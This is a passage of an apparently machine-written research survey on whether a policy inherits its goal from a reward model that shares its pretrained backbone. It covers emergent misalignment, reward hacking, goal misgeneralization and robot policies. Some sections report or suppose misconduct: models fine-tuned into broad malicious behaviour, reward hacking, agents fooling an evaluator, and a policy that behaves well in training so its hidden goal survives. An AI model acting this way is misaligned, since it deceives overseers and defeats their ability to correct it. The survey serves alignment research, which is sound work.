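A model could in principle learn to give bad financial advice and change in no other way. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who compared this narrow solution with general misalignment using measures of efficiency and stability, and found general misalignment much easier to reach. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. They searched for a run that learned the task as well as the others but behaved better elsewhere, and found no meaningful example. The apparent differences between runs shrank as they evaluated more samples.

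A model's hidden states on a set of test questions before the bad training were also enough, on their own, to predict 20–50% of the variation in how harmful its answers to those questions would be afterwards. This was true of both the original pretrained model and the instruction-tuned one. Much of the variation remained unexplained, and different training sets had different effects on the same model, so the starting concepts do not determine the outcome alone.

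Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a more regular pattern. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field, then measured how often the models did so there and in other fields. If p is the rate in the trained field and q the rate in another, then approximately

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. With α = −1 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to about 16% of questions in the other field. A model at 84% would reach about 31%.

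For each pair of fields, models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon families fell close to the same line. For medical advice and home repairs, the line accounted for 97% of the variation. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophancy.

These results support the third step, since some concepts seem much easier to select than others. They give less support to the fourth. Mukherjee and colleagues tried weight decay and low-rank fine-tuning, two common ways to limit how far training changes the weights. Both reduced broad misconduct mainly by reducing how much the model learned in the trained field.

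The choice of layers to train mattered more. In the medical and home-repair case, training only the first three layers gave a β of 0.63, and training only the last three gave 0.37. For sycophancy, which spread almost completely to the other fields, the choice made little difference.

A penalty on the model's behaviour can have a broader effect if it has the right target. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, argue that a language model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. The effects of training that changes this persona should spread widely, while the effects of training under a prompt that evokes a very different character should stay local. Across 120 fine-tuned models, training had narrower effects the further the training prompt's persona was from the default, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1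 8B.

They then added a KL penalty to preserve a reference persona they had chosen during reinforcement learning. This reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading) from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. Staying near the starting model can thus protect a pretrained persona, but the ordinary KL penalty in RLHF doesn't target a chosen persona.

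### Whose concept training selects

These experiments make it hard to argue that fine-tuning builds a policy's dispositions from nothing. Pretrained concepts sometimes steer the policy in situations that training never covered, which is the third grade of inheritance described earlier. But these aren't necessarily the concepts the grader used to score the policy.

In the reinforcement learning experiment of Wang and colleagues, the judge rewarded inaccurate answers in one field. A policy that had inherited the judge's criterion would have given wrong answers about, say, car maintenance, and perhaps about other subjects. The trained policies also gave malicious and illegal advice, which was not part of that criterion. Two pretrained concepts, "inaccurate" and something like "a bad character", fitted the rewards, and the second influenced what the policies did elsewhere. How training selects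 between concepts that fit the rewards equally well is a separate question, but in this case it did not select the judge's concept alone.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the training on a version of o3-mini that had received no safety training, and it became substantially more misaligned. The instruction to the judge was the same, so the difference came from the starting policy. This fits the claim that the policy's own history shapes its goal, and it gives no special role to the grader's backbone.

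The experiment is not a direct test of inheritance, because the grader was a prompted judge rather than a reward model built from the policy, and the reward was deliberately perverse. A good reward might select an equally broad good character, as Belrose and Pope would expect, but the policy would still have acquired that character from its own pretraining.

### What the reward model's backbone adds

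All four steps of the optimists' argument concern the policy's backbone, so they apply equally if the rewards come from human raters, a program or a reward model of another family. Step 3 makes a common origin less important, because if "coin" is so natural that every capable network learns it, two unrelated networks will both have it. The similar lines that Mukherjee and colleagues found across model families also suggest that unrelated networks share concepts, although similar rates of misconduct do not prove that the models represent the personas in the same way.

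In the standard procedure, the policy receives only the score, so a shared backbone can help only by changing the scores. It might do this in two ways. First, it might make the scores easier to express in terms of concepts the policy already has. A reward model that adds a linear layer to a copy of the policy's backbone starts out computing a simple function of the policy's own concepts. A larger model from another family might score answers by a distinction the policy cannot represent, such as whether a proof has a subtle gap. The policy would then have to learn a substitute, perhaps whether the proof looks careful. The advantage of a shared backbone is greatest when the alternative is a much stronger scorer, and it weakens as training changes the two networks.

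The second possibility is that the two networks share a bias toward learning some concepts more easily than others. Human comparisons usually fit several concepts, and training the reward model selects one or a mixture of them. Training the policy on the scores involves a similar selection. Two copies of one network may well learn the same concepts, whereas unrelated networks might not. This is probably the best argument that sharing a backbone in particular passes on the goal, but it assumes that scoring finished answers and writing new ones favour the same concepts. Meta's helpfulness and safety reward models diverged even though both were trained to score answers.

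A shared bias would also pass on unintended goals. Suppose both networks can use "sounds confident" more easily than "is accurate", and the human comparisons seldom separate the two. The reward model will tend to give confident answers high scores, and the policy will tend to pursue confidence. This unintended goal would then have passed from one network to the other as the optimists predict. A reward model with a different bias might have been more likely to give the confident errors a low score.

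## The case that the policy forms its own goal anyway

Opponents doubt that scoring finished answers and writing new ones favour the same concepts, as the best argument for a shared backbone assumes. They can accept that the policy starts with the intended concept and that the reward model uses it, yet hold that the policy's goal comes from its own training. Their four main arguments are that scores do not identify the concept used to produce them, that the backbone contains proxies as well as the intended goal, that correct rewards in training do not determine behaviour elsewhere, and that judging requires different information from acting.

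### Scores do not reveal the concept behind them

The policy receives only a score, so training strengthens whatever computations made a high-scoring answer more probable, even if they have little to do with the reason for the score. *My AGI Threat Model* (Byrnes, 2021) compares crediting the wrong computations to a mistake by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found true love, when she was coming down with the flu.

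The reward model's own training has the same ambiguity, which Casper and colleagues say can remain even with unlimited human feedback. For the policy to learn the intended concept, the reward model therefore has to infer it correctly from human feedback, and the policy then has to infer it correctly from the reward.

A capable policy might know what the developers want, especially if it began as a copy of the reward model. But Ngo and colleagues argue that this knowledge does not determine its goals, because an optimisation algorithm, rather than the model, selects them for low training loss and for properties that networks favour, such as simplicity. If a proxy earns the same reward as the intended goal and is at least as simple, training will not favour the intended goal just because the policy knows what it is.

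This argument rules out the concept being transferred directly from the reward model to the policy, but the policy could still arrive at the same concept independently. The optimists expect this because both networks started with that concept.

### The backbone also contains the proxies

A backbone that represents coins probably also represents walls, and one that represents accuracy probably also represents a confident tone. Casper and colleagues describe a model pretrained on web text as a convenient rather than principled starting point for the policy. They also warn that a reward model may learn to reward a confident tone, and that the policy may then acquire the same preference.

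A toy calculation shows how a policy could favour a proxy even when the reward model does not. Suppose the log-odds that an agent moves right are

w_coin × coin + w_end × end,

where "coin" and "end" are the strengths with which its backbone represents the coin and the end of the level. Both weights start at zero. In every training level the two concepts appear together, with coin = 1 and end = 3. A policy-gradient update changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its concept, so w_end grows three times as fast as w_coin. It also multiplies a number three times as large. The end of the level therefore contributes nine times as much as the coin to what the agent learns, even if the reward model looked only at the coin.

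The reward model might have learned to respond only to the coin because people compared episodes with the coin in different places. But the policy's training can still be confounded, with the intended goal and a proxy always occurring together.

Further rounds of training may not correct a reward model that has learned a proxy. Casper and colleagues note that when developers collect new feedback on the policy's answers, features that the reward model overrates become more common in the data, while those it underrates disappear. People then have fewer chances to correct the reward model.

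Optimists can reverse the numbers in the toy example. If pretraining gives "coin" a strength of 3 and "end" a strength of 1, the coin dominates. Which concept dominates thus depends on how easily training can use the intended concept compared with its rivals, not only on whether the backbone contains it.

### Correct rewards leave behaviour elsewhere open

Casper and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization a lasting risk, because a policy in use can always face situations that differ from those in training. In CoinRun the proxy came from an accident of level design. Ngo and colleagues describe another experiment from the same research group in which the proxy was a means to the intended goal. The agent was rewarded for opening boxes, and each box required a key. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so collecting more keys was always useful. When keys outnumbered boxes in the test, the agent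 kept collecting keys it didn't need.

More varied training would remove many accidental correlations, but it might strengthen the correlation between acquiring resources and getting reward. Many real tasks require money, tools or other resources, so Ngo and colleagues expect that training across many tasks could consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them.

They also describe a case in which correct rewards would protect a wrong goal. Suppose a policy has a goal its developers did not intend. If it pursues only immediate results, it will act on that goal during training and score badly, and training will change it. If it plans further ahead and understands that it is in training, it may behave in ways that score well until training ends, to keep its goal. This behaviour would deserve its high score, and sharing a backbone with the policy would not change the score the reward model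 gives. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which such behaviour often persisted through safety training in the largest language models tested. The researchers had deliberately trained the models to behave this way, so the experiment does not show how often the behaviour would arise on its own.

These examples show that the policy can generalise wrongly, but not that it usually will. Ngo and colleagues also cite a favourable case, in which InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French. They suggest that it had learned a concept of obedience that applied across languages. "Follow instructions" may also be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English", in which case a preference for simple goals would favour what the designers wanted.

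### Judging and acting require different information

A reward model scores a finished answer, whereas a policy must choose each token before the rest of the answer exists. Recognising a sound proof is different from knowing which first line will lead to one. The formula for the ideal policy, given earlier for whole answers, makes the difference exact when applied to one token at a time:

π*(token | text so far) = π_start(token | text so far) × G(text so far + token) / G(text so far).

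Here G(text) is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the starting model might finish the text. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to begin with "Yes" or "No". "Yes" answers get a reward of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, while "No" answers always get 1. With β = 1, G is about 4.19 after "Yes" and 2.72 after "No", so the ideal policy begins with "Yes" about 61% of the time.

The reward model computes r but doesn't need to compute G. To act on the reward model's concept, the policy has to anticipate which choices will lead to outputs that fit it. In training, the policy may do equally well by using another sign that a high score is likely, such as a confident opening.

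A policy can still have a goal in a stronger sense than just showing such signs. Ngo and colleagues say that a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent that learns separate models of its current state, the effects of its actions, and reward. It generates many sequences of actions, predicts the result of each, and compares the results using its reward model.

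In an agent like PlaNet, the planner uses the reward model, so the reward model's concept can directly guide action. But if the reward model is biased, improving the agent's predictions may only help it plan more competently towards the wrong goal. A language-model policy usually has no separate planner, so any similar process has to develop within its layers. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that the ingredients of planning can form this way. For instance, networks trained only to act in a simple car-racing game also learned to predict the outcomes of their actions. They leave open how far existing policies plan implicitly.

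### Must the values match the reward?

Byrnes based a broader argument on the difference in inputs. His imagined agent learns a world-model, a planner, and a value function that rates plans. A separate calculator supplies the rewards that train the value function. The calculator might take in camera images or the state of a button, while the value function takes in concepts from the world-model.

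Byrnes argues that people can like football only because they have a concept of football. They might enjoy coming across a pattern they had never conceived of, but they could not plan to bring it about. Conversely, people can like or dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, which an ordinary reward calculator cannot evaluate. Byrnes originally concluded that the value function must differ from the reward function.

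A commenter replied that this difference was irrelevant because the two were never meant to be equal. In standard reinforcement learning, the correct value function is the solution to a problem that the reward function and the world set. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which for a fixed way of acting is

V(s) = r(s) + γ × (average of V(s′)),

where s is the present state, s′ is the next one, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The commenter's example was an agent rewarded for being high up. Near the top of a slide, its reward is high but its value is low, because it will soon be at the bottom. If the agent passes through heights of 3, 2 and 1 before reaching 0, and γ is 0.9, its value at the top is 3 + 1.8 + 0.81 = 5.61. An agent that stays on a platform at height 1 has a value of 10, although its immediate reward is only a third as large.

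Byrnes accepted the point and changed the text to say that the value function might differ from the sum of the rewards. The correction also matters for inheritance, because a policy that had perfectly adopted the reward model's goal would have learned how to bring about what the reward model scores highly. It would not contain a copy of the reward model, and what it had learned might look quite different inside the network.

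Even under the amended claim, the value function may be wrong in situations that training did not cover, which is a serious problem. For example, penalties for lying may teach an agent either to avoid lying or to avoid getting caught. An agent's concepts may also change. If it wants to do what a person wants, it may later learn that people have contradictory wishes, which would leave its goal unclear. The commenter agreed that such interpretations are hard to rule out, and suggested judging a value function by whether its predictions are ever catastrophically wrong, since good predictions on average would not be enough.

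A shared backbone weakens Byrnes's original argument in one respect. Byrnes allowed that a reward calculator could evaluate abstract ideas if it were itself an advanced AI system. A reward model copied from the policy comes close to this exception, because it starts with every concept the policy has. But it still judges finished answers, whereas the policy chooses the next step. Byrnes was also describing a system that starts with random weights and keeps learning after deployment, so its concepts can outgrow its reward calculator. A language model that stops training before release has less opportunity to outgrow its reward model.

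### Turner's alternative

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, agrees that a policy's goals can differ from its reward but denies that developers should try to make them match. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward changes a policy's computations, but the policy need not represent or want reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. At those moments its network is probably processing information about the trash, the can and the robot's movements, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn that the button controls its training without wanting to press it.

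Turner also rejects the argument that selecting policies for high reward must produce policies whose goal is reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red one around, then training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as it selects for pursuing reward. The same ambiguity makes confounded training dangerous, and Turner uses it to show that reward is only one of many possible goals.

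Turner's essay is also relevant to the reply to Byrnes. Some learning algorithms provably find the optimal policy for a given reward, but the proofs assume conditions such as very thorough exploration. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so Turner thinks we can learn little from these proofs about what real agents will value. The Bellman equation defines the correct solution but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

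In a second essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022), Turner criticises the plan of first finding an objective that captures what people want and then building a system that has internalised it. Turner compares the training objective to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. An agent trained to want high evaluations of its diamond production would not care about diamonds. It would look for plans that fooled the evaluator, and Turner was 95% confident that any such evaluator would have flaws the agent could exploit.

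The hope that a policy will inherit its reward model's goal is ambiguous. The policy might acquire the concept "diamond", or it might acquire the goal of producing whatever the reward model scores highly. The two could be indistinguishable in training. Turner wants the first and considers the second dangerous, because that goal would include every mistake the reward model makes.

Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* was weakest for policies that start from a pretrained language model, which is the case that matters here. The essay covers policy-gradient training, but Turner said that starting from a pretrained model would change the policy's initial computations in ways the essay had not analysed. In a footnote, Turner suggests that updates follow existing concepts. For example, an agent that already runs from wolves and is frightened by a bear can easily learn to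 run from large furry animals. This resembles the optimists' claim that training selects pretrained concepts, but the concepts belong to the policy, and the reward model's backbone plays no part. A pretrained policy may also know what a grader is before reinforcement learning begins, so the grader's approval could become its goal. OpenAI has measured such reward-seeking by making a model choose between a grader and an opposing authority.

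### What counts as inner alignment

Researchers often call the problem of giving a policy the right objective outer alignment, and the problem of getting the policy to optimise that objective inner alignment. Under these definitions, CoinRun is a failure of inner alignment. A researcher who writes as davidad (2022), in *Reframing inner alignment*, proposed a different division. Its first task is to find a function J that scores whole policies, including their behaviour in situations that never arise in training, so that any policy with a nearly maximal score is desirable. The second is to find a policy π for which

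|J(π) − max J| < ε,

where max J is the best score any policy could achieve and ε is a small permitted shortfall. Davidad calls the tasks Reward Specification and Adequate Policy Learning.

In CoinRun, J would cover levels with the coin in the middle. The agent would fail by scoring far below the maximum, whatever goal it represented internally. Davidad argues that an internal copy of the objective is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A computer upload of an ethical person could be safe even though it contained many objectives, and a policy with the right objective could still cause a disaster through incompetence.

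Erik Jenner objected in the comments that this requires J to handle problems that researchers usually assign to inner alignment, such as detecting a policy that behaves well only during training. Davidad answered that J would not need to detect deception itself, because a dangerous policy must do something bad in some situation, and that would worsen its score on J. But J would need a realistic model of the environment, and davidad conceded that computing J would probably be extremely hard. Turner thought it extremely probable that some policies could exploit flaws in J to score well while doing harm. Davidad classified this as a failure of outer alignment.

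Part of the disagreement is therefore about how to classify the same failure. Under either classification, an ordinary reward model is far from being J, because it scores individual answers rather than whole policies.

Jenner and davidad also disagreed about the value of looking inside a policy. Two networks can behave identically in every situation yet compute their behaviour differently. Davidad argued that a safety test that passes one and fails the other is unreliable, because training might find a harmful policy in a form the test misses. Jenner thought an imperfect test could still help by steering training away from the simplest deceptive policies. If researchers found the reward model's concept inside a policy, Jenner could treat this as useful evidence, but davidad would still want a guarantee about behaviour.

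### Predictions for a shared backbone

In a hypothetical version of CoinRun, the agent and the reward model start from the same pretrained network, which already recognises coins. As in the original, the rewards are correct and the coin moves only after training.

Those who expect inheritance predict that the agent will usually go to the coin. If Ngo, Casper and Byrnes are right, the agent may still run to the end if that goal is easier to learn, and placing the coin elsewhere in some training levels should help more than sharing a backbone. On Turner's account, the result depends on what the agent's network was computing when it earned its rewards. Changing the agent's pretraining could therefore change its goal, but changing the reward model's pretraining should make no difference if the scores stay the same. Davidad's reframing requires a limit on how badly the agent can do across all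 levels, which a common origin does not provide. It does not predict which goal the agent will learn.

Even if the agent goes to the coin, sharing the backbone may not have helped, because the agent's own pretraining might be enough. A better test would train identical copies of the agent with two equally accurate reward models, one built from the agent's checkpoint and one from an unrelated network. If inheritance depends on sharing, agents trained with the related reward model should go to the moved coin more often. If the opponents are right, the two groups of agents should not differ consistently unless their reward models gave different scores during training.

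## Evidence from game and robot agents rewarded by pretrained models

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 to supervise a small network that learned to navigate mazes. Their experiment helps test whether a scorer's understanding of the goal is enough to correct an agent that shares nothing with the scorer.

### A maze agent supervised by GPT-4

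They used the maze in which Langosco and colleagues' mouse had learned to go to the top right corner instead of to the cheese. In training, the cheese lay at random within a region around that corner, and the size of the region ranged from 1 to 10 across runs. In the test it could be anywhere. One agent trained for 75 million time steps on the game's own reward, 10 points for reaching the cheese. A second agent did the same for two-thirds of that time, and then the researchers intervened:

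1. They described the set-up to GPT-4, showed it sample episodes as text, and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, its answer identified the problem that training did not distinguish the cheese from its location.
2. They followed its suggestion to vary the location, and recorded 158 episodes of the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere. From these they formed about 1,800 pairs, and GPT-4 chose the better episode in each. It saw every pair in both orders, because it tended to favour whichever episode came second.
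3. They fitted a reward model, a small convolutional network, to these choices. When the network predicted a clear preference, it matched GPT-4's at least 95% of the time, but it picked up only about half of GPT-4's clear preferences.
4. They resumed training on the original mazes, with the reward model's scores in place of the game's reward.

Both agents earned the maximum reward in training at every region size. In the test, the second agent did better than the first at sizes 2 to 7 and 9, with the largest gain at size 4. It did no better at sizes 8 and 10, where the cheese had moved around enough in training for the first agent to generalise fairly well.

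It also did no better at size 1. There the cheese was always in the corner, so, as in CoinRun, the two goals could not be distinguished by any score. In a larger region, a mouse that went straight to the corner would sometimes miss the cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory attribute the improvement to a penalty the reward model had learned for this. When they averaged the new reward with the game's own, the penalty had too little weight to help in regions smaller than 4.

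GPT-4's understanding of the goal therefore helped only where training let its scores distinguish the goal from the proxy. Even then, the agent may not have acquired the concept of cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory report that it learned a location rather than a feature under every reward they used. They suggest that location may be simpler to learn or more prominent in the agent's observations. If they are right, the new reward weakened the agent's tendency to go to the corner without making cheese its goal.

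In the same experiment, GPT-4 was much better at judging paths than at finding them. It could tell whether a given path reached the cheese 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but it solved only 10% of the mazes itself.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) had earlier gone further by training a *CoinRun* agent on levels that separated the two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. Their algorithm compared the rewarded levels with unrewarded images from 50 levels in which the coin had moved. It then proposed a reward for each goal, and a person could choose the one for reaching the coin. After 100,000 steps of training with this reward on levels with moved coins, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of new levels, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary agent and 55.5% for a program that simply kept moving right. Unlike the ordinary agent, it also turned back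 for a coin it had passed. The algorithm is proprietary, so it is hard to say how it arrived at the concept of a coin, but the agent came to pursue the coin only after training on levels where reaching the end did not earn the reward.

### Which concepts survive training to act

Unlike these game agents, many robot policies start with pretrained concepts. A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model that developers have fine-tuned to output movements, usually by imitating recorded demonstrations. Researchers can use these policies to test whether a concept is still available after a network learns to act, and whether the policy uses it. They can't use them to test whether a goal passes from a reward model to a policy, because imitation uses no reward model.

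Pretraining matters for such policies. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned nine vision-language models into robot policies by the same method, adding less than 1% new parameters. When they started from random weights, performance fell sharply on two simulated benchmarks. But a model's skill at answering questions about images poorly predicted how well it controlled a robot. On SimplerEnv, a set of tasks such as stacking cubes and picking up a carrot, the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) succeeded 60.4% of the time, and the largest (31 billion) succeeded 44.8% of the time.

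The pretrained visual features also had to change. On Calvin, a benchmark in which the robot attempts five tasks in a row, a policy built on Google's PaliGemma completed 3.5 tasks on average, but only 0.5 when its vision encoder (the part that turns images into vectors) was frozen during training. Zhang and colleagues initially suspected that the simulated scenes just looked unfamiliar, so they first trained a Qwen model to predict robot actions from real images. They then trained the final policy with the encoder frozen. Its success rate rose from 27.6% to 45.7% if the encoder had been allowed to learn during the earlier stage, but was 28.0% if it had not. They conclude that describing a scene and controlling a robot in it require different features. Opponents of inheritance make a similar claim about judging and acting.

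However, changing the features too much can make the policy worse. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* that preparing a model for robot work with low-rank fine-tuning gave a more reliable starting point than changing all its weights. They identify the original pretrained representation as a key source of the policy's performance.

*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) compared the robot policy OpenVLA with Prismatic, the vision-language model it was built on, to find out which concepts a policy keeps. OpenVLA had to place a carrot on whichever board matched an instruction, while Prismatic only had to say where that board was. Both succeeded 69% of the time when the instruction named a colour. Prismatic scored 62% on both public-information signs, such as "no dogs allowed", and weather symbols, while OpenVLA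 scored 24% on the signs and 32% on the symbols. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA kept the concept of colour because colour, unlike the other concepts, is useful for control and appears in robot data.

Adding a second term to the training loss partly repaired the damage. This term rewarded the policy for keeping its visual representations close to those of a frozen vision model. Success with unfamiliar objects rose from 49% to 61%, and recognition of colours and shapes improved, but most of the symbolic concepts did not recover. Freezing the policy's own vision encoder left success near zero in every test.

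A larger comparison suggests that the policy still contains some of the missing concepts. In *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) turned 1,720 questions into a task in which a robot arm answers by putting a cube on one of two pictures. Knowledge of colour again survived, with six policies scoring 86–91%. On most richer concepts, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenVLA scored 48% on emotions and 50% on celebrities, whereas Prismatic had scored 82% and 99% when answering in words.

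Linear probes could still recover some information about the right answer from the policies' middle layers. In π0, a policy from Physical Intelligence, the best probes averaged 65% on the vision-language part of the network and 55% on the part that generates movements. For OpenVLA, the figures were 69% and 65%. These policies inherited the concept in the weakest sense, that of having it available, but it had little effect on their actions.

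Comparisons with the source models need care. PaliGemma, from which π0 was built, scored 47% on colour when it answered in words, whereas π0 scored 86% by moving the cube, so the verbal test evidently missed something PaliGemma knew. A similar problem may explain a result in *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), in which training on robot data alone cut Qwen3-VL's score on an object-recognition test from 88.87% to 0.04%. The test asks yes-or-no questions, so a model that had forgotten every object but still answered would get about half right. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, so the score is weak evidence of what it could still recognise.

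Further training can also bring back abilities that seem lost. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that robot policies that had become much worse at old tasks often regained their performance after very little fine-tuning. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) restores language abilities without further training, by merging the parameters of two existing models. This result is weaker evidence that the policy had kept those abilities, because merging can put back what fine-tuning removed.

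### Protecting the backbone

One cause of the damage is how developers attach the robot controls. π0 adds an action expert, a new module with random starting weights, to a pretrained backbone. While the expert learns, its errors also change the backbone. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) found that this made the robot worse at following instructions. For example, π0 picked up a piece of trash when told to put a spoon in a bin.

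Their remedy lets the expert read the backbone's hidden states but stops the expert's gradients from reaching the backbone's weights. The backbone instead learns by predicting movements written as tokens and by training on ordinary image-and-text data. This improved instruction following. The image-and-text data was especially important when the robot had to move objects it had not seen in training. Freezing the backbone failed here too, because its pretrained features were insufficient for control.

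Other evidence on mixing in such data is less consistent. Magma, which was trained on both kinds of data, was the clear exception in the cube experiment, scoring 94% on celebrities and 80% on traffic signs. InternVLA-M1 was also trained on both but scored 52% and 53%. In *TwinBrainVLA*, an equal mixture of robot and image-question data did not prevent the loss of visual understanding. Developers can therefore preserve pretrained concepts in a policy, but starting from a model that has those concepts does not guarantee that the policy will keep them.

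### Finding an object without reaching for it

Even when a policy can locate the object it should fetch, it may base its movements on something else. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested a robot policy trained to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When researchers removed the bottle, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed on empty air. When they put the bottle back and replaced the instruction with meaningless letters, the arm made nearly the same movements as before.

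*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) finds the same habit in several policies, all of which kept high success rates on a standard benchmark without any instruction. When the instruction named a different object from the one in training, the policies' grasps fell around both objects. The cause resembles the one in CoinRun. *LangForce* (2026) points out that in much robot data the scene almost determines the task. If every scene with salad dressing comes with a request for it, a policy that does the usual thing in that scene makes the same movements as one that follows the instruction. Driess and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their protected policy still sometimes ignored instructions.

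A policy can fail this way even while it tracks the object correctly. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) examined π0.5, a successor to π0, and related models. When researchers moved an object, the models' attention for its name followed it to the new position. But the instruction could also trigger a familiar movement directly, and this shortcut could override the location the model had found.

This comes close to the imagined version of CoinRun in which the agent already recognises coins. The policy has a pretrained concept of the object and finds it in the image, but the arm still follows a proxy that fitted the training data. This result counts against the view that an available concept will usually become the goal. It does not settle the question for reinforcement learning, because a demonstration specifies every movement and may encourage a policy to memorise a path, while a score leaves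 the policy free to find its own way to the object.

### Policies and rewards from one model

Two systems do combine a pretrained policy with a reward from the same model or model family. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, started from PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. They first trained it on recorded robot episodes to do two things: imitate the movements, and predict how many more time steps the task would take. They then froze one checkpoint from this stage as the reward model and continued to train another as the policy. For each action, the reward was

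r = d(before) − d(after),

where d is the predicted number of steps to go. If an action reduces the prediction from 12 to 9, it earns 3.

The prediction reflects how long the people who recorded the episodes would have needed. If V = −d, and γ is the discount applied to later rewards, the reward can be split into two parts:

r = (1 − γ) V(after) + [γ V(after) − V(before)].

The second part speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. The first part determines the best policy, and it favours situations from which a human operator would soon finish. With γ = 0.9, as in the experiments, the two parts in the example are −0.9 and 3.9. The frozen model therefore rewards closeness to finishing, judged by how people would do the task, which is a proxy for completing it.

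With real robots that pushed blocks around a table, success rose from about 63% to 87% or more after practice that added only about 3% to the full set of recorded episodes. The robots also practised a task that was new to both the policy and the reward model, pushing a toy banana to a named part of the table. Bananas tend to spin when pushed in the wrong place, and the policy learned to push at the middle or the tips. After about eight hours, success had risen from 63% to 85%.

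To measure what pretraining contributed, Ghasemipour and colleagues replaced the reward model with two weaker versions, while the policy always started from the full PaLI. One version had the same architecture but random starting weights. The other was only partly pretrained, combining a vision model and a language model that had never trained together. The full PaLI reward model gave the best results. The random one gave the worst, and often produced little improvement when recorded data was scarce. With 20% of the recorded data, the full reward model produced better policies than the partly pretrained one did with 80%.

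This ablation shows that pretraining makes a better reward model, but it cannot isolate the benefit of sharing that pretraining with the policy. The full PaLI reward model was both the most capable and the most closely related to the policy, so either property could explain its success. Ghasemipour and colleagues also trained policies without the pretraining, but left them out of the reinforcement learning experiments because they did so badly at imitation. The tests measured success at the instructed tasks, and none distinguished a policy pursuing the intended goal from one pursuing a proxy that had earned the same reward.

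*SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) describes a larger-scale system whose agent is a small Gemini model that plays video games with a virtual keyboard and mouse. The team trained it on gameplay mixed with the kind of data originally used to train Gemini, and found this mixture crucial for keeping the model's general abilities. After reinforcement learning, the agent's scores were lower than the original model's by a relative 8% on a coding test, 15% on mathematics and 20% on science.

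The agent could act on what it retained from pretraining. Told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this meant the red one and went there. It also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay training was in English. Both cases favour inheritance, because pretrained concepts guided how the agent responded to instructions unlike those in its gameplay training. However, these abilities depend on the agent's own pretraining, and it showed them before any Gemini model began to reward it.

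That came in a later stage, in which a separate Gemini model scored videos of the agent's play from 0 to 100. The agent practised in ASKA, a survival game it had not trained on before. At first it passed the success mark of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and eventually it passed that mark on all of them. In another experiment, it practised in computer-generated city scenes and then improved on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes.

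The reward model also supplied these test scores, so they would not reveal a policy that had learned to satisfy the model in some unintended way. A separate test in which people directed the agent through ASKA gives some reassurance. After practising on tasks set by Gemini, the agent progressed far enough within an hour to build a shelter, well beyond what the original agent managed. The team did not try a reward model from another family or a policy built on another backbone, so the results do not show whether the common origin of the policy and reward model helped.

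### The same reward with a different policy

None of these experiments keeps the reward fixed while varying the policy's backbone, which would test the policy's role in inheritance. Ghasemipour and colleagues varied the reward model but kept the policy the same. Zhang and colleagues varied the policy's backbone in *VLM4VLA*, but trained by imitation rather than with a reward.

A fair comparison needs policies of similar ability, since a policy that cannot do the task at all reveals little about its goal. The *VLM4VLA* results suggest that such pairs exist, because policies built on PaliGemma 2 and Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 57.3% and 58.3% of the time on SimplerEnv. Researchers could train both with one frozen reward model built on PaliGemma 2, in scenes where the intended object is always in the same place, and then test them with the object moved.

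Repeating the experiment with an equally accurate reward model built on Qwen3-VL would also test whether it helps for the policy and reward model to come from the same family. If one policy went to the moved object more often than the other under both reward models, its own pretraining would probably be the cause. If each policy went there more often with the reward model from its own family, sharing a family probably helped.

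## Whether two copies of one model keep the same concepts

When a reward model and a policy start from the same checkpoint, the reward model learns to score answers and the policy learns to write them or to act. What they still share afterwards depends on how much each kind of training changes what the checkpoint learned in pretraining. Researchers have mostly studied the two kinds of training separately.

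### What remains after a model learns to score

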